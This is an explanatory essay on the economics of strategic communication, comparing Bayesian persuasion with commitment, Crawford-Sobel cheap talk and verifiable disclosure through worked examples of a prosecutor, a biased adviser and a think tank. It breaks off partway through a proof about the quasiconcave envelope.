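# Commitment in persuasion, cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

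## What does a sender promise when it commits to a reporting rule?

Strategic communication is the part of game theory about talk between people who want different things. A sender knows a fact that a receiver needs for a decision but cannot find out for herself. For example, a prosecutor reports the findings of an investigation to a judge, or an adviser tells a minister how large a budget the health service needs. The receiver knows that the sender wants to influence her decision. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much she can learn anyway and which of the two gains from it.

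Most of the results depend on what constrains the sender. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studied cheap talk, in which messages have no direct effect on payoffs, prove nothing and bind nobody. At about the same time, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied verifiable disclosure, in which the sender may withhold information but cannot lie. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorted most theoretical work on direct communication into these two families. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gave the sender the power of commitment, which means that he chooses a reporting rule in advance and then follows it.

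### Priors, posteriors and equilibrium

The state is the fact that matters for the decision, such as whether the defendant is guilty. The receiver starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible state. After reading the message, she updates her prior by Bayes' rule to get her posterior. Suppose a prosecutor tells a judge that a defendant is guilty. The judge's posterior probability of guilt is the share of guilty people among all the defendants this prosecutor would call guilty. She stays at her prior if he calls every defendant guilty, and becomes certain if he says it only of the guilty.

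So she cannot interpret a message without some idea of the sender's habits. A reporting rule puts those habits into figures: for each state, it gives the probability of each message. (Economists also write "information structure", "experiment" or "signal" for the same object. The last of these is confusing, since in ordinary speech a signal would be the message itself.)

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies, one for each party, that neither wants to change given what the other does. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) spells out the usual version. In every state, the sender sends the message that serves him best, given how the receiver reacts. The receiver takes the action that serves her best given her beliefs, which she forms by applying Bayes' rule to the sender's actual strategy. Even though she is right about how the sender behaves, the two may still fail to communicate.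 In what economists call a babbling equilibrium, the receiver ignores every message, so the sender has no reason to put information into them, and she is right to ignore them because they are noise.

### The parts of a commitment

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) breaks commitment, as economists use the term, into three promises. The sender fixes a reporting rule before the state is known, honestly tells the receiver which rule he chose, and then draws his messages from that rule. A sender could keep some of these promises and break others, and the damage depends on which ones he breaks.

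If a prosecutor breaks the promise to fix the rule early, he already knows how the evidence looks when he chooses the investigation. He will choose a thorough or a weak one to suit the case, and a judge who realises this will draw conclusions from the choice itself, before any result comes in.

The promise to announce the rule settles what the messages mean. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the receiver then faces a decision problem, since she knows how often the sender uses each message in each state and can calculate her best action. Babbling, in which the messages carry no information, can therefore arise only if the sender chooses an uninformative rule. If the sender announces nothing, the receiver has to infer his rule from his incentives, and more than one guess may be self-confirming.

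Following the rule is the hardest promise to keep, because the sender will sometimes benefit from breaking it. A prosecutor who has promised to report "innocent" in some cases could get a conviction in each of them by reporting "guilty" instead.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) sets out the order of moves under full commitment. The table compares this order with those in cheap talk and verifiable disclosure.

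| Moment | Full commitment | Cheap talk | Verifiable disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the state arises | Sender chooses a rule; receiver sees it | Nobody moves | Nobody moves |
| The state arises | Sender may or may not see it | Sender sees it | Sender sees it |
| The message | Comes from the announced rule | Sender picks any message he likes | Sender tells the truth or keeps quiet |
| The decision | Receiver updates on the rule she knows | Receiver updates on the rule she expects | Receiver updates on proof, or on silence |

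The sender makes none of the three promises in cheap talk or verifiable disclosure. Under verifiable disclosure, he announces no rule and chooses his message after he knows the state, but limits on which messages he can send protect the receiver. In Little's analogy, the sender is a go-between who receives a subordinate's report and decides whether to pass it to a superior. He can withhold the report but cannot rewrite it.

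Frechette (2017) presented a game that puts these cases on a single scale. The sender chooses a rule, and the receiver sees it. The sender then learns the colour of a ball, red or blue, and may secretly revise his choice. The receiver's message comes from the announced rule with probability ρ and from the revision with probability 1 − ρ. When the sender may name either colour, ρ = 1 is full commitment and ρ = 0 is cheap talk. When he may only name the true colour or send nothing, ρ = 0 is verifiable disclosure.

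Under full commitment, the sender does not need to know the state. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, observe that a prosecutor may never learn whether the defendant is guilty, and that a doctor orders a test without knowing the diagnosis. It is enough that the evidence tends to differ depending on the state.

### A prosecutor who always wants a conviction

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the prosecutor and judge both know this. The judge gets 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever her posterior probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Preferences like his, which rank the receiver's actions the same way in every state, are called state-independent.

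With no report, the judge stays at 0.3 and acquits everyone. If the prosecutor commits to revealing the truth, she convicts 30 percent of the time. He can do better than that. Let him say "guilty" of every guilty defendant and also of a fraction x of the innocent ones. When the judge hears "guilty", her posterior is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x),

and this stays at 0.5 or above as long as 0.7x does not exceed 0.3, which means x can go up to 3/7. He sets x = 3/7, and the probability of conviction is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

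In an example with 1,000 defendants, 300 are guilty. The prosecutor reports "guilty" for all 300 and for 300 of the 700 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts all 600. She knows the reporting rule, so she knows that half of the people she convicts are innocent. But she cannot tell which half, so acquitting any of them would be no better than convicting.

No other rule gives the prosecutor a higher chance of conviction. If he sometimes reported "innocent" for a guilty defendant, he would lose that conviction and make his "guilty" reports less convincing. Calling fewer innocent people guilty would make the judge more confident than she needs to be to convict, and he would win fewer convictions.

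The prosecutor's report changes the judge's verdict in most cases, but she gains nothing from it because it doesn't make her more accurate. If she acquitted everyone, she would reach the just verdict in 70 percent of cases. Under the prosecutor's rule, she correctly convicts the 300 guilty defendants and correctly acquits 400 innocent ones, which is also 70 percent.

The calculation assumes that a judge whose belief in guilt is exactly 0.5 convicts, but this matters little here. The prosecutor could report 42 percent of innocent defendants as guilty instead of 3/7, which lifts the posterior just above 0.5 and still wins him 59.4 percent of cases. *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) gives a variant where the assumption about ties matters a great deal. The judge can convict with either of two sentences that she regards as equally good, and the prosecutor finds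 one of them worse than an acquittal. The same reporting rule then earns him 0.5 or −0.5, depending on which sentence she picks. The paper also shows that such cases are exceptional. In finite models, the sender's equilibrium payoff does not depend on how the receiver breaks ties if each action she might take is the single best one at some belief.

### An adviser with a fixed bias

The second example uses the game that Crawford and Sobel studied. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver chooses an action a and loses (a − θ)², so she wants the action to match the state. The adviser loses (a − θ − b)², with b = 0.12, so he always wants an action 0.12 higher than she does. If the best action for her is 0.40, he prefers 0.52. Unlike the prosecutor, he wants a higher action when θ is higher.

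After any message, the receiver's best action is the mean of her posterior; call it m. The adviser's expected loss after that message is

E[(m − θ − b)²] = E[(m − θ)²] − 2b E[m − θ] + b².

The middle term is zero because m is the mean of θ, and the first term is the variance that remains in the receiver's posterior. So the adviser expects to lose that variance plus b², while the receiver expects to lose only the variance. The difference is 0.0144 under every rule, so the rule that is best for the receiver is also best for the adviser, and he commits to revealing everything.

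With no report, the receiver's loss is the variance of the prior, 1/12 or about 0.0833, and the sender's is about 0.0977. A rule that reported only whether θ is above or below one half would cut the receiver's loss to about 0.0208 and the sender's to about 0.0352. Full revelation cuts them to 0 and 0.0144.

Little gives the intuition in a similar model where the two parties have some interest in common. The receiver's posteriors must average out to her prior, whichever rule the sender adopts. If she expected the adviser's reports to raise her estimate on average, she should already hold the higher estimate. The average action in the example is therefore 0.5 under every rule. Since the adviser cannot raise that average by the extra 0.12 he wants, he may as well help her to be accurate.

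Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a constant bias like this as a sunk cost. In their model, a lobbyist's favourite policy is a weighted average of the right policy and a fixed target. He commits to full disclosure if more than half of the weight is on the right policy, and to no disclosure if less than half is. How far away the fixed target is makes no difference. The adviser's favourite action moves one for one with the state, so he is well above the threshold for full disclosure.

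| Example | Outcome | No report | Full commitment | Truth always revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Probability of conviction | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Judge | Probability of a just verdict | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Adviser | Expected loss | 0.0977 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |
| Adviser's receiver | Expected loss | 0.0833 | 0 | 0 |

Commitment helps the receiver in the adviser's case but does not help the judge. In both cases the sender would like to break the commitment once he sees the state. If θ is 0.40 and the receiver takes reports at face value, the adviser gains by reporting 0.52. If the receiver has no reason to think the adviser will resist doing this, the receiver stops taking his reports at face value. The adviser is then left with statements vague enough that he has no wish to distort them.

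### The concave envelope

Both solutions can be read off a graph. For the prosecutor, the horizontal axis is the judge's posterior probability of guilt and the vertical axis is the prosecutor's payoff, which is 0 below a posterior of 0.5 and 1 from 0.5 upwards. A reporting rule splits the prior into several posteriors, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the only restriction is that the posteriors average out to the prior. The prosecutor's rule produces a posterior of 0.5 with probability 0.6 and a posterior of 0 with probability 0.4, which average to the prior of 0.3. If a rule leads to two posteriors, the sender's expected payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the graph. The prosecutor's best line runs from the origin to the point where the posterior is 0.5 and the payoff is 1, and its height at 0.3 is 0.6. The concave envelope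 gives the best height at every possible prior. It is the smallest concave function that nowhere falls below the original graph, which here is 2μ for a prior μ up to 0.5 and 1 beyond that. A sender gains by committing to an informative rule exactly when the envelope lies above the graph at the prior. The adviser's payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, so lines between points on its graph lie above it, and his best rule leaves the receiver certain.

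### Where commitment comes from

Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that the assumption is strong, and they name settings where they think it roughly holds. Their courtroom example relies on *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process if he fails to disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. The prosecutor will gladly hand over unfavourable evidence, so the judge sees everything. They admit that the example also requires the prosecutor to control which evidence comes into existence. If an unexpected witness appears, the prosecutor must report that too, even if it doesn't fit his plan.

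Clinical trials come closer to the full set of promises. Major biomedical journals will consider a randomised trial only if the researchers entered it in a public registry before enrolling any patients, and a study that departs from its registered design loses its validity. These requirements cover the early choice, the announcement and much of the follow-through. A soft drink maker that runs a public taste test does not need to promise anything, since the audience sees both the design and the result. Commitment is often weaker inside organisations. Firms and university departments follow fixed procedures for performance and tenure reviews, sometimes under contract and sometimes only to protect their reputation.

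A school that commits to a grading policy may already know the state, which here is how able each student is. Kamenica argues that this is not a problem as long as employers know how the school assigns grades and the student body is large enough for its mix of abilities to be predictable.

He also treats police patrols as a reporting rule, following a model by Edward Lazear. Suppose 20 officers can each watch one mile of a 100-mile road, the fine for speeding is 100, and a driver gains 40 per mile from speeding. If the police spread themselves at random over the whole road, the expected fine is 20 per mile and drivers speed everywhere. If they always watch the same 20 miles, drivers slow down only there. If they announce that they patrol at random within one 50-mile stretch, the expected fine there is 40 per mile, just enough to deter speeding on all 50 miles. As in the prosecutor example,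 the police pool watched miles with as many unwatched ones as they can while still deterring speeding, and this works only while they keep to the plan.

A weaker condition can sometimes replace the promise to follow the rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses his test in public, sees the result in private and may then conceal any part of it, as long as what he does say is verifiable. They prove that the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. The sender must still choose the test publicly, because the receiver has to know which test he ran. Kamenica doubts that the equivalence matters much in practice, because most applications fit the full-commitment model better.

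### Why some economists doubt it

Many economists are uneasy with the commitment assumption. Bergemann and Morris write that it "may be problematic in many settings" but keep it as a benchmark. They add that an analyst can use the same mathematics without assuming a committed sender, to find the range of outcomes that could arise under any pattern of information. This use requires no promise, so it doesn't matter whether commitment is realistic, but the analysis no longer describes how a particular sender persuades.

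Little finds full commitment a stretch for most conversation between individuals and implausible for election campaigns, where the pressure to exaggerate is high. He thinks it fits partisan media better, because the people in charge give broad guidance on slant and do not dictate each story. He grants that a small chance of deviation changes the results only slightly, and that repeated dealings can sometimes produce the same outcome as commitment. But proving that reputation could have the same effect as commitment does not show that real senders persuade by committing.

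A less noticed assumption is that the sender's payoff is at least partly convex in the receiver's beliefs. Otherwise, committing to an informative rule doesn't benefit the sender. The prosecutor's payoff meets this condition because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting once her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. If she could instead set a sentence in proportion to that belief, and he valued sentences in proportion to their length, he would be indifferent between all rules, because her average belief would be 0.3 under any of them. In the original example, he also needs a fairly good idea of where her threshold lies.

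In Kamenica and Gentzkow's lobbying model, an interest group pays for a fully revealing study or for none, yet they note that industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. They suggest that readers may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be unable to commit not to distort results, or that the payoffs may differ from those in the model. The pattern alone does not show which explanation is right, but the second would mean that commitment fails in the kind of setting the model was meant for.

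Even when the sender cannot commit, the full-commitment solution gives an upper bound on what he can gain. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much from persuasion as he would in any other communication game with the same preferences and prior. The prosecutor therefore cannot raise the probability of conviction above 0.6 by communicating, whatever his power to commit. The judge may do better when he has none. If he has provable evidence, she may learn the whole truth, since she can read his silence as bad news for his case. She would then reach the just verdict every time instead of 70 percent of the time.

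## How much can a sender convey when its messages are not binding?

Suppose the adviser can no longer commit but nothing else changes, so he still wants an action 0.12 higher than the receiver does. He would reveal everything if he could commit, but in cheap talk, as Crawford and Sobel showed, he can only tell her which of a few ranges the state θ falls in.

If sender and receiver want the same thing in every state, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives both sides the payoffs of babbling. According to a 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomas Schelling drew this contrast in 1960, and Crawford and Sobel wrote their paper to deal with the cases in between.

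### Why the adviser cannot reveal everything

The receiver knows that the adviser would like to inflate his reports by 0.12, so she could subtract 0.12 from whatever he says. But then he would add 0.24. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) point out in *Clearly Biased Experts* that when rules force experts to declare their interests, a decision maker can adjust for the bias, but the expert then has a reason to exaggerate further.

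The messages can be thought of as a menu of actions. Messages don't directly affect payoffs and prove nothing, so the adviser can obtain any action on the menu, whatever he knows. He picks the one closest to θ + 0.12. If the menu contained every action from 0 to 1, he would choose an action higher than θ, the one meant for him, unless θ was exactly 1.

So there must be gaps between the actions on the menu. The adviser switches from one action to the next higher one when θ + 0.12 passes the midpoint between them, so he chooses the lower action only when θ is at least 0.12 below that midpoint. The receiver understands this and sets the lower action at the average θ for which the adviser chooses it, so that action is also at least 0.12 below the midpoint. Neighbouring actions must therefore be at least 0.24 apart, and only a few can fit between 0 and 1.

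There is always an equilibrium with a single action on the menu, even when the adviser's bias is small or zero. In this equilibrium, called babbling, the receiver chooses 0.5 after every message, so the adviser may as well pick his message at random.

### Deriving the intervals

In every equilibrium of the model, the sender divides the range of θ into intervals and reports only which interval θ is in. Let the endpoints of the intervals be 0 = t₀ < t₁ < … < t_N = 1, and let b be the bias. When the receiver learns that θ lies between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, she chooses the midpoint of that interval.

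An adviser whose θ is exactly at a cut must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If he preferred one of them, so would advisers just across the cut, and they would switch. His loss depends only on the distance from his ideal action, tᵢ + b, so this ideal must lie halfway between the two actions on offer:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (t₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + t₍ᵢ₊₁₎)/2 ].

Rearranging gives

t₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − t₍ᵢ₋₁₎) + 4b.

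Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. If two neighbouring intervals were equally long, the midpoint between their actions would be the cut between them, and an adviser at the cut would prefer the higher action. Making the upper interval 4b longer raises its action by 2b and the midpoint by b, which is just enough to make that adviser indifferent between the two actions.

If the first interval has length w, the N intervals add up to Nw + 2bN(N − 1), and this must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, an equilibrium with N intervals exists only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. The largest possible N is therefore

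N* = the smallest whole number that is at least −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b).

Each number of intervals from 1 to N* has exactly one equilibrium outcome. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in Crawford and Sobel's proof that these partition equilibria exist and gave a counterexample. They also supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

With b = 0.12, the formula gives N* = 2, because three intervals would require 1.44 < 1. The first interval has length w and the second w + 0.48, so w = 0.26. The adviser says whether θ is below or above 0.26, and the receiver chooses 0.13 if it is below and 0.63 if it is above. An adviser who knows that θ is 0.26 wants 0.38, which is halfway between the receiver's two choices.

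The low message is much more precise than the high one. The adviser always wants to push the action up, so a low report goes against his bias and the receiver can learn more from it. A high report could come from many advisers who would like her to think θ is high, and it has to cover a wide range of θ, or advisers with lower θ would send it too.

The table shows how the best available equilibrium changes with the bias. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) work through biases of 0.1 and 0.05 in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*.

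| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Cuts | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.0833 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.0308 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.0159 |
| 0.01 | 7 | six, from 0.023 to 0.737 | 0.0033 |

Communication improves as the two parties' preferences come closer together, but many intervals are possible only when the bias is very small. Once the bias reaches a quarter of the range of θ, the adviser can convey nothing. The derivation of that threshold assumes that the adviser wants a higher action when θ is higher. It does not apply to the prosecutor, because he wants a conviction in every state and his preference never switches from one verdict to the other.

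### What the lack of commitment costs the adviser

As under commitment, the adviser's expected loss is the receiver's plus b², so he bears in full every loss of information that she suffers.

| Situation at b = 0.12 | Receiver's expected loss | Adviser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| Cheap talk with two intervals | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |
| Commitment to say whether θ is above ½ | 0.0208 | 0.0352 |
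| Commitment to reveal everything | 0 | 0.0144 |

The sender's bias gains him nothing, since the average action is still 0.5. But because he would raise the average action if he could, the receiver gets poorer information, and both are worse off.

The adviser would not keep even the modest promise in the third row, to say truthfully whether θ is above or below 0.5. If she believed him, she would choose 0.25 after "below" and 0.75 after "above". An adviser with θ = 0.45 wants 0.57, which is closer to 0.75, so he would say "above", as would every adviser with θ between 0.38 and 0.5. Moving the cut down to 0.26 removes this temptation but makes the high message vaguer.

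### Why economists expect the informative equilibrium

At b = 0.12, babbling and the two-interval equilibrium are both possible, and the theory gives no immediate reason to expect one over the other. Most applied work assumes the equilibrium with the most intervals. The usual justification is that, before the adviser learns θ, both parties expect to do better in it.

Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this compelling, because the adviser speaks after he has learned θ, and some advisers then prefer babbling. An adviser with θ = 0.38 gets the action he wants, 0.5, if the receiver ignores him, but gets 0.63 in the two-interval equilibrium. Advisers with θ between 0.195 and 0.445, a quarter of all cases, are better off under babbling. The standard tests for implausible equilibria in signalling games don't rule out babbling, because they restrict what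 the receiver may think when she sees a message that nobody was supposed to send, and in cheap talk a babbling sender can use every message at random.

Chen and colleagues' own criterion, "no incentive to separate", requires that the adviser with the lowest possible θ do at least as well in equilibrium as he would if the receiver knew his θ exactly. If she knew that θ was 0, she would choose 0, which is 0.12 below his ideal. Under babbling she chooses 0.5, which is 0.38 above his ideal, so he would rather she knew θ, and babbling fails the test. In the two-interval equilibrium she chooses 0.13, only 0.01 above his ideal, so that equilibrium passes. They prove that when preferences meet a regularity condition, as they do in the adviser's game, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes.

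One defence of the criterion lets the adviser prove that θ is no higher than its true value. He usually wants to seem higher, but an adviser with θ = 0 would use this proof to escape from babbling. No adviser needs it in the most informative equilibrium. Another defence adds a small chance that the adviser always tells the truth and that the receiver always believes him, or a small cost of lying. As the chance or the cost shrinks to zero, the equilibria approach only outcomes that meet the criterion. The proofs assume that advisers with higher θ never send lower messages, and Chen and colleagues point out that the argument from honest advisers and believing receivers fails without some such assumption.

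Gordon and colleagues restrict the game so that a higher θ never leads to a lower message, and a higher message never leads to a lower action. Each side then repeatedly adjusts to the other's previous strategy. In the adviser's game with two messages, if he sends the high message only when θ is above a cut t, the receiver's actions are t/2 and (1 + t)/2, and the adviser's best reply moves the cut to t/2 + 0.13. If he starts by honestly reporting whether θ is above one half, the cut moves from 0.5 to 0.38, then to 0.32 and 0.29, and approaches 0.26. If he starts by always sending the high message, the receiver takes the unused low message to mean θ = 0 and would answer it with 0. Advisers with θ below 0.13 then switch to the low message, and the cut rises from there towards 0.26.

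They prove that this process reaches the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, provided there are enough messages and only one equilibrium outcome passes the test of Chen and colleagues. Repeatedly deleting dominated strategies, meaning those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, leads to the same equilibrium. They concede that this deletion procedure predicts behaviour badly in some well-known games. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik (2005) reached the same equilibrium by letting the sender publicly destroy a little money and then shrinking the amount to zero. He advises caution because the argument needs a strong restriction on the receiver's beliefs.

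These arguments assume that players understand the game and each other. *Fragile Meaning*, an experiment published in 2024 and summarised on the journal's page for a paper by Joseph Farrell, suggests that they can fail when players are unsure what language they share. Sender and receiver agreed about the best action in every state, and some messages had an obvious meaning, but the experimenters made it uncertain whether those messages were available. Behaviour came closer to an equilibrium in which receivers ignore messages, even though both sides would have earned more by using them.

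### What the words mean

An equilibrium determines which advisers pool together but not the words they use. The adviser could say "low" when θ is below 0.26 and "high" when it is above, or the other way round, as long as the receiver knows which. Gordon and colleagues compare this to describing a white house as *blanche* in Paris and *biały* in Warsaw. When they add an ordering of messages, an adviser with an upward bias uses only the highest ones, so exaggeration becomes normal and the receiver allows for it.

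Farrell's 1993 paper, *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, started from the fact that people share a language. The receiver therefore understands an unexpected message, which Farrell called a neologism, and only has to decide whether to believe it. A neologism is credible if exactly the advisers it describes would gain from the receiver believing it. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism would upset it.

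Babbling fails this test at b = 0.12. Suppose the adviser says "θ is below 0.173". If she believes him, she chooses about 0.087, and the advisers who prefer that to 0.5 are exactly those with θ below 0.173. The two-interval equilibrium also fails. If the adviser says "θ is above 0.593" and she believes him, she chooses 0.797, and the advisers who prefer that to 0.63 are exactly those with θ above 0.593. Chen and colleagues note that whenever this model has several equilibria, none is neologism-proof.

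The second neologism would not work for long. Once the receiver expected advisers above 0.593 to use it, she would infer that the ordinary high message came from advisers between 0.26 and 0.593, and would respond to it with 0.427 instead of 0.63. Advisers with θ as low as 0.49 would then prefer to claim that θ was above 0.593, so the claim would no longer be true. A new message can therefore pass Farrell's test without being part of an equilibrium, because the test covers only its first use, before the receiver has learned to expect it.

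Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. The credibility of the neologism predicted how senders departed from an equilibrium, and receivers seemed to understand why they did.

### Several subjects and several advisers

An adviser who reports on more than one subject may be able to say something useful however biased he is. Suppose he advises on the health and defence budgets. The receiver's ideal level for each is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and he wants each to be higher than that by the same amount b. He tells her only which department needs more, and she gives that department 2/3 and the other 1/3. He has no reason to lie, because the total is 1 whichever department he names and he agrees with her about which should get more. Her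 expected loss on each budget falls from 0.0833 to 0.0556, even if b is so large that he could convey nothing about either budget alone. Chakraborty and Harbaugh showed in earlier work that rankings like this are credible when the subjects are similar enough.

*Clearly Biased Experts* extends the idea to experts with state-independent preferences. In its example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It wants the audience to think both are serious, but cares four times as much about the first. The possible states form a square, and the network reports only which side of a line through the centre the truth is on. Rotating the line through half a circle swaps the two sides and so reverses the network's preference between the two messages, which means that at some angle in between it must be indifferent. If the two scandals are independent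 and every level of seriousness is equally likely, one message at that angle leads the audience to estimates of 0.44 and 0.74 for the two scandals, and the other to 0.56 and 0.26. Four times the first estimate plus the second comes to 2.5 in both cases. The network has no reason to lie, because any gain from a higher estimate for one scandal is offset by a lower estimate for the other.

With two advisers as well as two subjects, the receiver may learn everything. Battaglini (2002) proved in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that this is generically possible however large the conflicts of interest are. In the simplest case, one adviser is biased only about health and the other only about defence. The receiver asks each adviser about the subject on which he has no bias and ignores anything he says about the other subject. Each adviser then influences only the decision on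 which he agrees with her, so he tells the truth. When both advisers are biased on both subjects, she can instead ask each about a combination of the subjects that his bias does not affect, provided the two biases do not point in the same direction.

This depends on the advisers knowing the facts exactly. If their information contained errors and the two needs were related, an adviser's statement about defence would also help her estimate the health budget. She would want to use it for both, which would give him a reason to distort it.

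A second adviser helps less when there is only one subject. In the preliminary paper *Monotonic Cheap Talk*, Lu (2018) studied equilibria in which advisers never send lower messages when the state is higher and the receiver responds to higher messages with higher actions. In these equilibria, the advisers still report in intervals, and the receiver always falls short of full information by some minimum amount.

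## What if the sender wants the same thing in every state?

The news network in the last section can say something credible because its two messages trade one scandal off against the other, but the prosecutor has only one subject. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) worked out how much any sender with state-independent preferences can gain from cheap talk, and how much more he could gain if he could commit.

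If the sender's preferences are the same in every state, every message he uses in equilibrium must give him the same expected payoff. Otherwise, he would always send a message with a higher expected payoff. The adviser in the earlier example, by contrast, prefers the low message when θ is low and the high one when θ is high.

Under this condition, the prosecutor never wins a conviction, whereas with commitment he wins 60 percent of cases. The judge's posteriors must average 0.3, so at least one message leaves her at 0.3 or below. She acquits after that message and he gets 0, so every other message must give him 0 too. He could still truthfully separate defendants with a 10 percent chance of guilt from those with a 40 percent chance, since she acquits both groups and he has no reason to mislead her.

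### A think tank with a favourite reform

Lipnowski and Ravid open with a sender who does better. A think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is. Whichever reform is good, the think tank earns 1 if she passes reform 1, 2 if she passes reform 2 and 0 if she passes neither. She passes a reform if she is more than 3/4 sure that it is good, and at exactly 3/4 she is indifferent between it and the status quo. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) gives her payoffs of 3 for the status quo, 4 for a good reform and 0 for a bad one, which produce this threshold.

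With no report, she keeps the status quo and the think tank earns 0. If it reported honestly and she believed it, it would earn 1 or 2 depending on the state. But if she believed its reports, it would name reform 2 in every state, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

The think tank can solve this by making its favourite message less reliable. It always says "reform 2" when reform 2 is good, and also says it one time in three when reform 1 is good. The lawmaker's posterior for reform 2 after that message is

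(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4,

so she is indifferent, and she passes reform 2 half the time. The message is now worth ½ × 2 = 1 to the think tank. Saying "reform 1", which it does only when reform 1 is good, is also worth 1, because she always passes reform 1 after hearing it. The think tank has nothing to gain from switching messages in either state.

A think tank with full commitment would use the same reporting rule, but the lawmaker would respond differently. Because the think tank is bound to the rule, she can pass reform 2 every time she hears "reform 2", and the think tank earns 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3. Without commitment, if she responded this way, the think tank would say "reform 2" in every case.

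| Situation | Think tank's expected payoff | Lawmaker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 0 | 3 |
| Best cheap-talk equilibrium | 1 | 3.33 |
| Commitment to name the good reform | 1.5 | 4 |
| Best rule under full commitment | 1.67 | 3.33 |

The lawmaker does equally well in the second and fourth rows because she gets the same information in both and is indifferent at the only belief where her action differs.

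### Securable payoffs

Lipnowski and Ravid turn this example into a general method. They call a payoff securable if there is a reporting rule such that, when the receiver believes the rule and breaks ties in the sender's favour, every message gives the sender at least that payoff. The sender need not be willing to follow the rule. Honest reporting secures a payoff of 1 for the think tank, because the worse of its two honest messages gives it 1.

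They prove that a payoff at least as high as the sender would get with no report can arise in equilibrium exactly when it is securable. The "only if" direction is immediate, since every message the sender uses in an equilibrium gives him the same payoff, and his reporting rule therefore secures it.

For the other direction, suppose a rule secures some payoff s, and one of its messages gives the sender more than s. Mixing false reports into that message moves the posterior it produces in a straight line towards the prior. The sender gets s or less at the prior, so along the way his payoff must either reach s or jump past it. The think tank's payoff, for example, jumps from 2 to 0 when the lawmaker's belief in reform 2 falls below 3/4. At a jump the receiver is indifferent between actions, and by randomizing between them she can give the sender any payoff in the gap. We mix in enough false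 reports to reach the point nearest the prior where his payoff can equal s. We do the same for every message and adjust how often he sends each one so that the posteriors still average to the prior. Every message then gives him exactly s, so he is willing to follow the new rule.

Applying the method to honest reporting by the think tank makes both messages less informative. The think tank names the good reform three times in four, and the lawmaker's posterior for reform 2 is either 1/4 or 3/4. The think tank still earns 1, but the lawmaker is no better off than with no report, since she is indifferent after either message.

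Under full commitment, the sender chooses the rule with the highest average payoff across messages. In cheap talk, he can earn only as much as a rule's worst message gives him. He can always make favourable news less convincing, but this does not help with news that harms him. His best rule is therefore the one whose worst message gives him the most. The think tank can earn at most 1 in cheap talk, because the lawmaker's posterior for reform 2 averages one half. Some message must leave it at one half or lower, and she never passes reform 2 after that message.

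### The quasiconcave envelope

Like the solution under commitment, the best cheap-talk payoff can be read off a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. It lies on the graph's quasiconcave envelope, the lowest quasiconcave function that never falls below the graph. A function is quasiconcave if its value between two points is never lower than the smaller of its values at those points. With two states, Steg and colleagues compare finding the envelope to filling in the valleys of a landscape and looking at the skyline.

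The think tank's graph has height 1 when the belief in reform 2 is at most 1/4, height 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and height 2 from 3/4 upwards. Filling the valley raises the middle section to 1, the payoff in the equilibrium above. The prosecutor's graph rises from 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5 and never falls, so it has no valley to fill. The envelope is therefore the graph itself, and its height at 0.3 is 0.

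Lipnowski and Ravid prove in general that the envelope gives the best cheap-talk payoff. Let w(μ) be the highest securable payoff at the prior μ. The proof has three steps.

- w is never below the graph, because the sender can always say nothing.
- w is quasiconcave. Suppose μ is a weighted average of two other priors, μ′ and μ″. The sender can combine the best rules for μ′ and μ″ in the same proportions. The worst message of the combined rule is the worse of the two rules' worst messages, so w(μ) is at least the smaller of w(μ′) and w(μ″).
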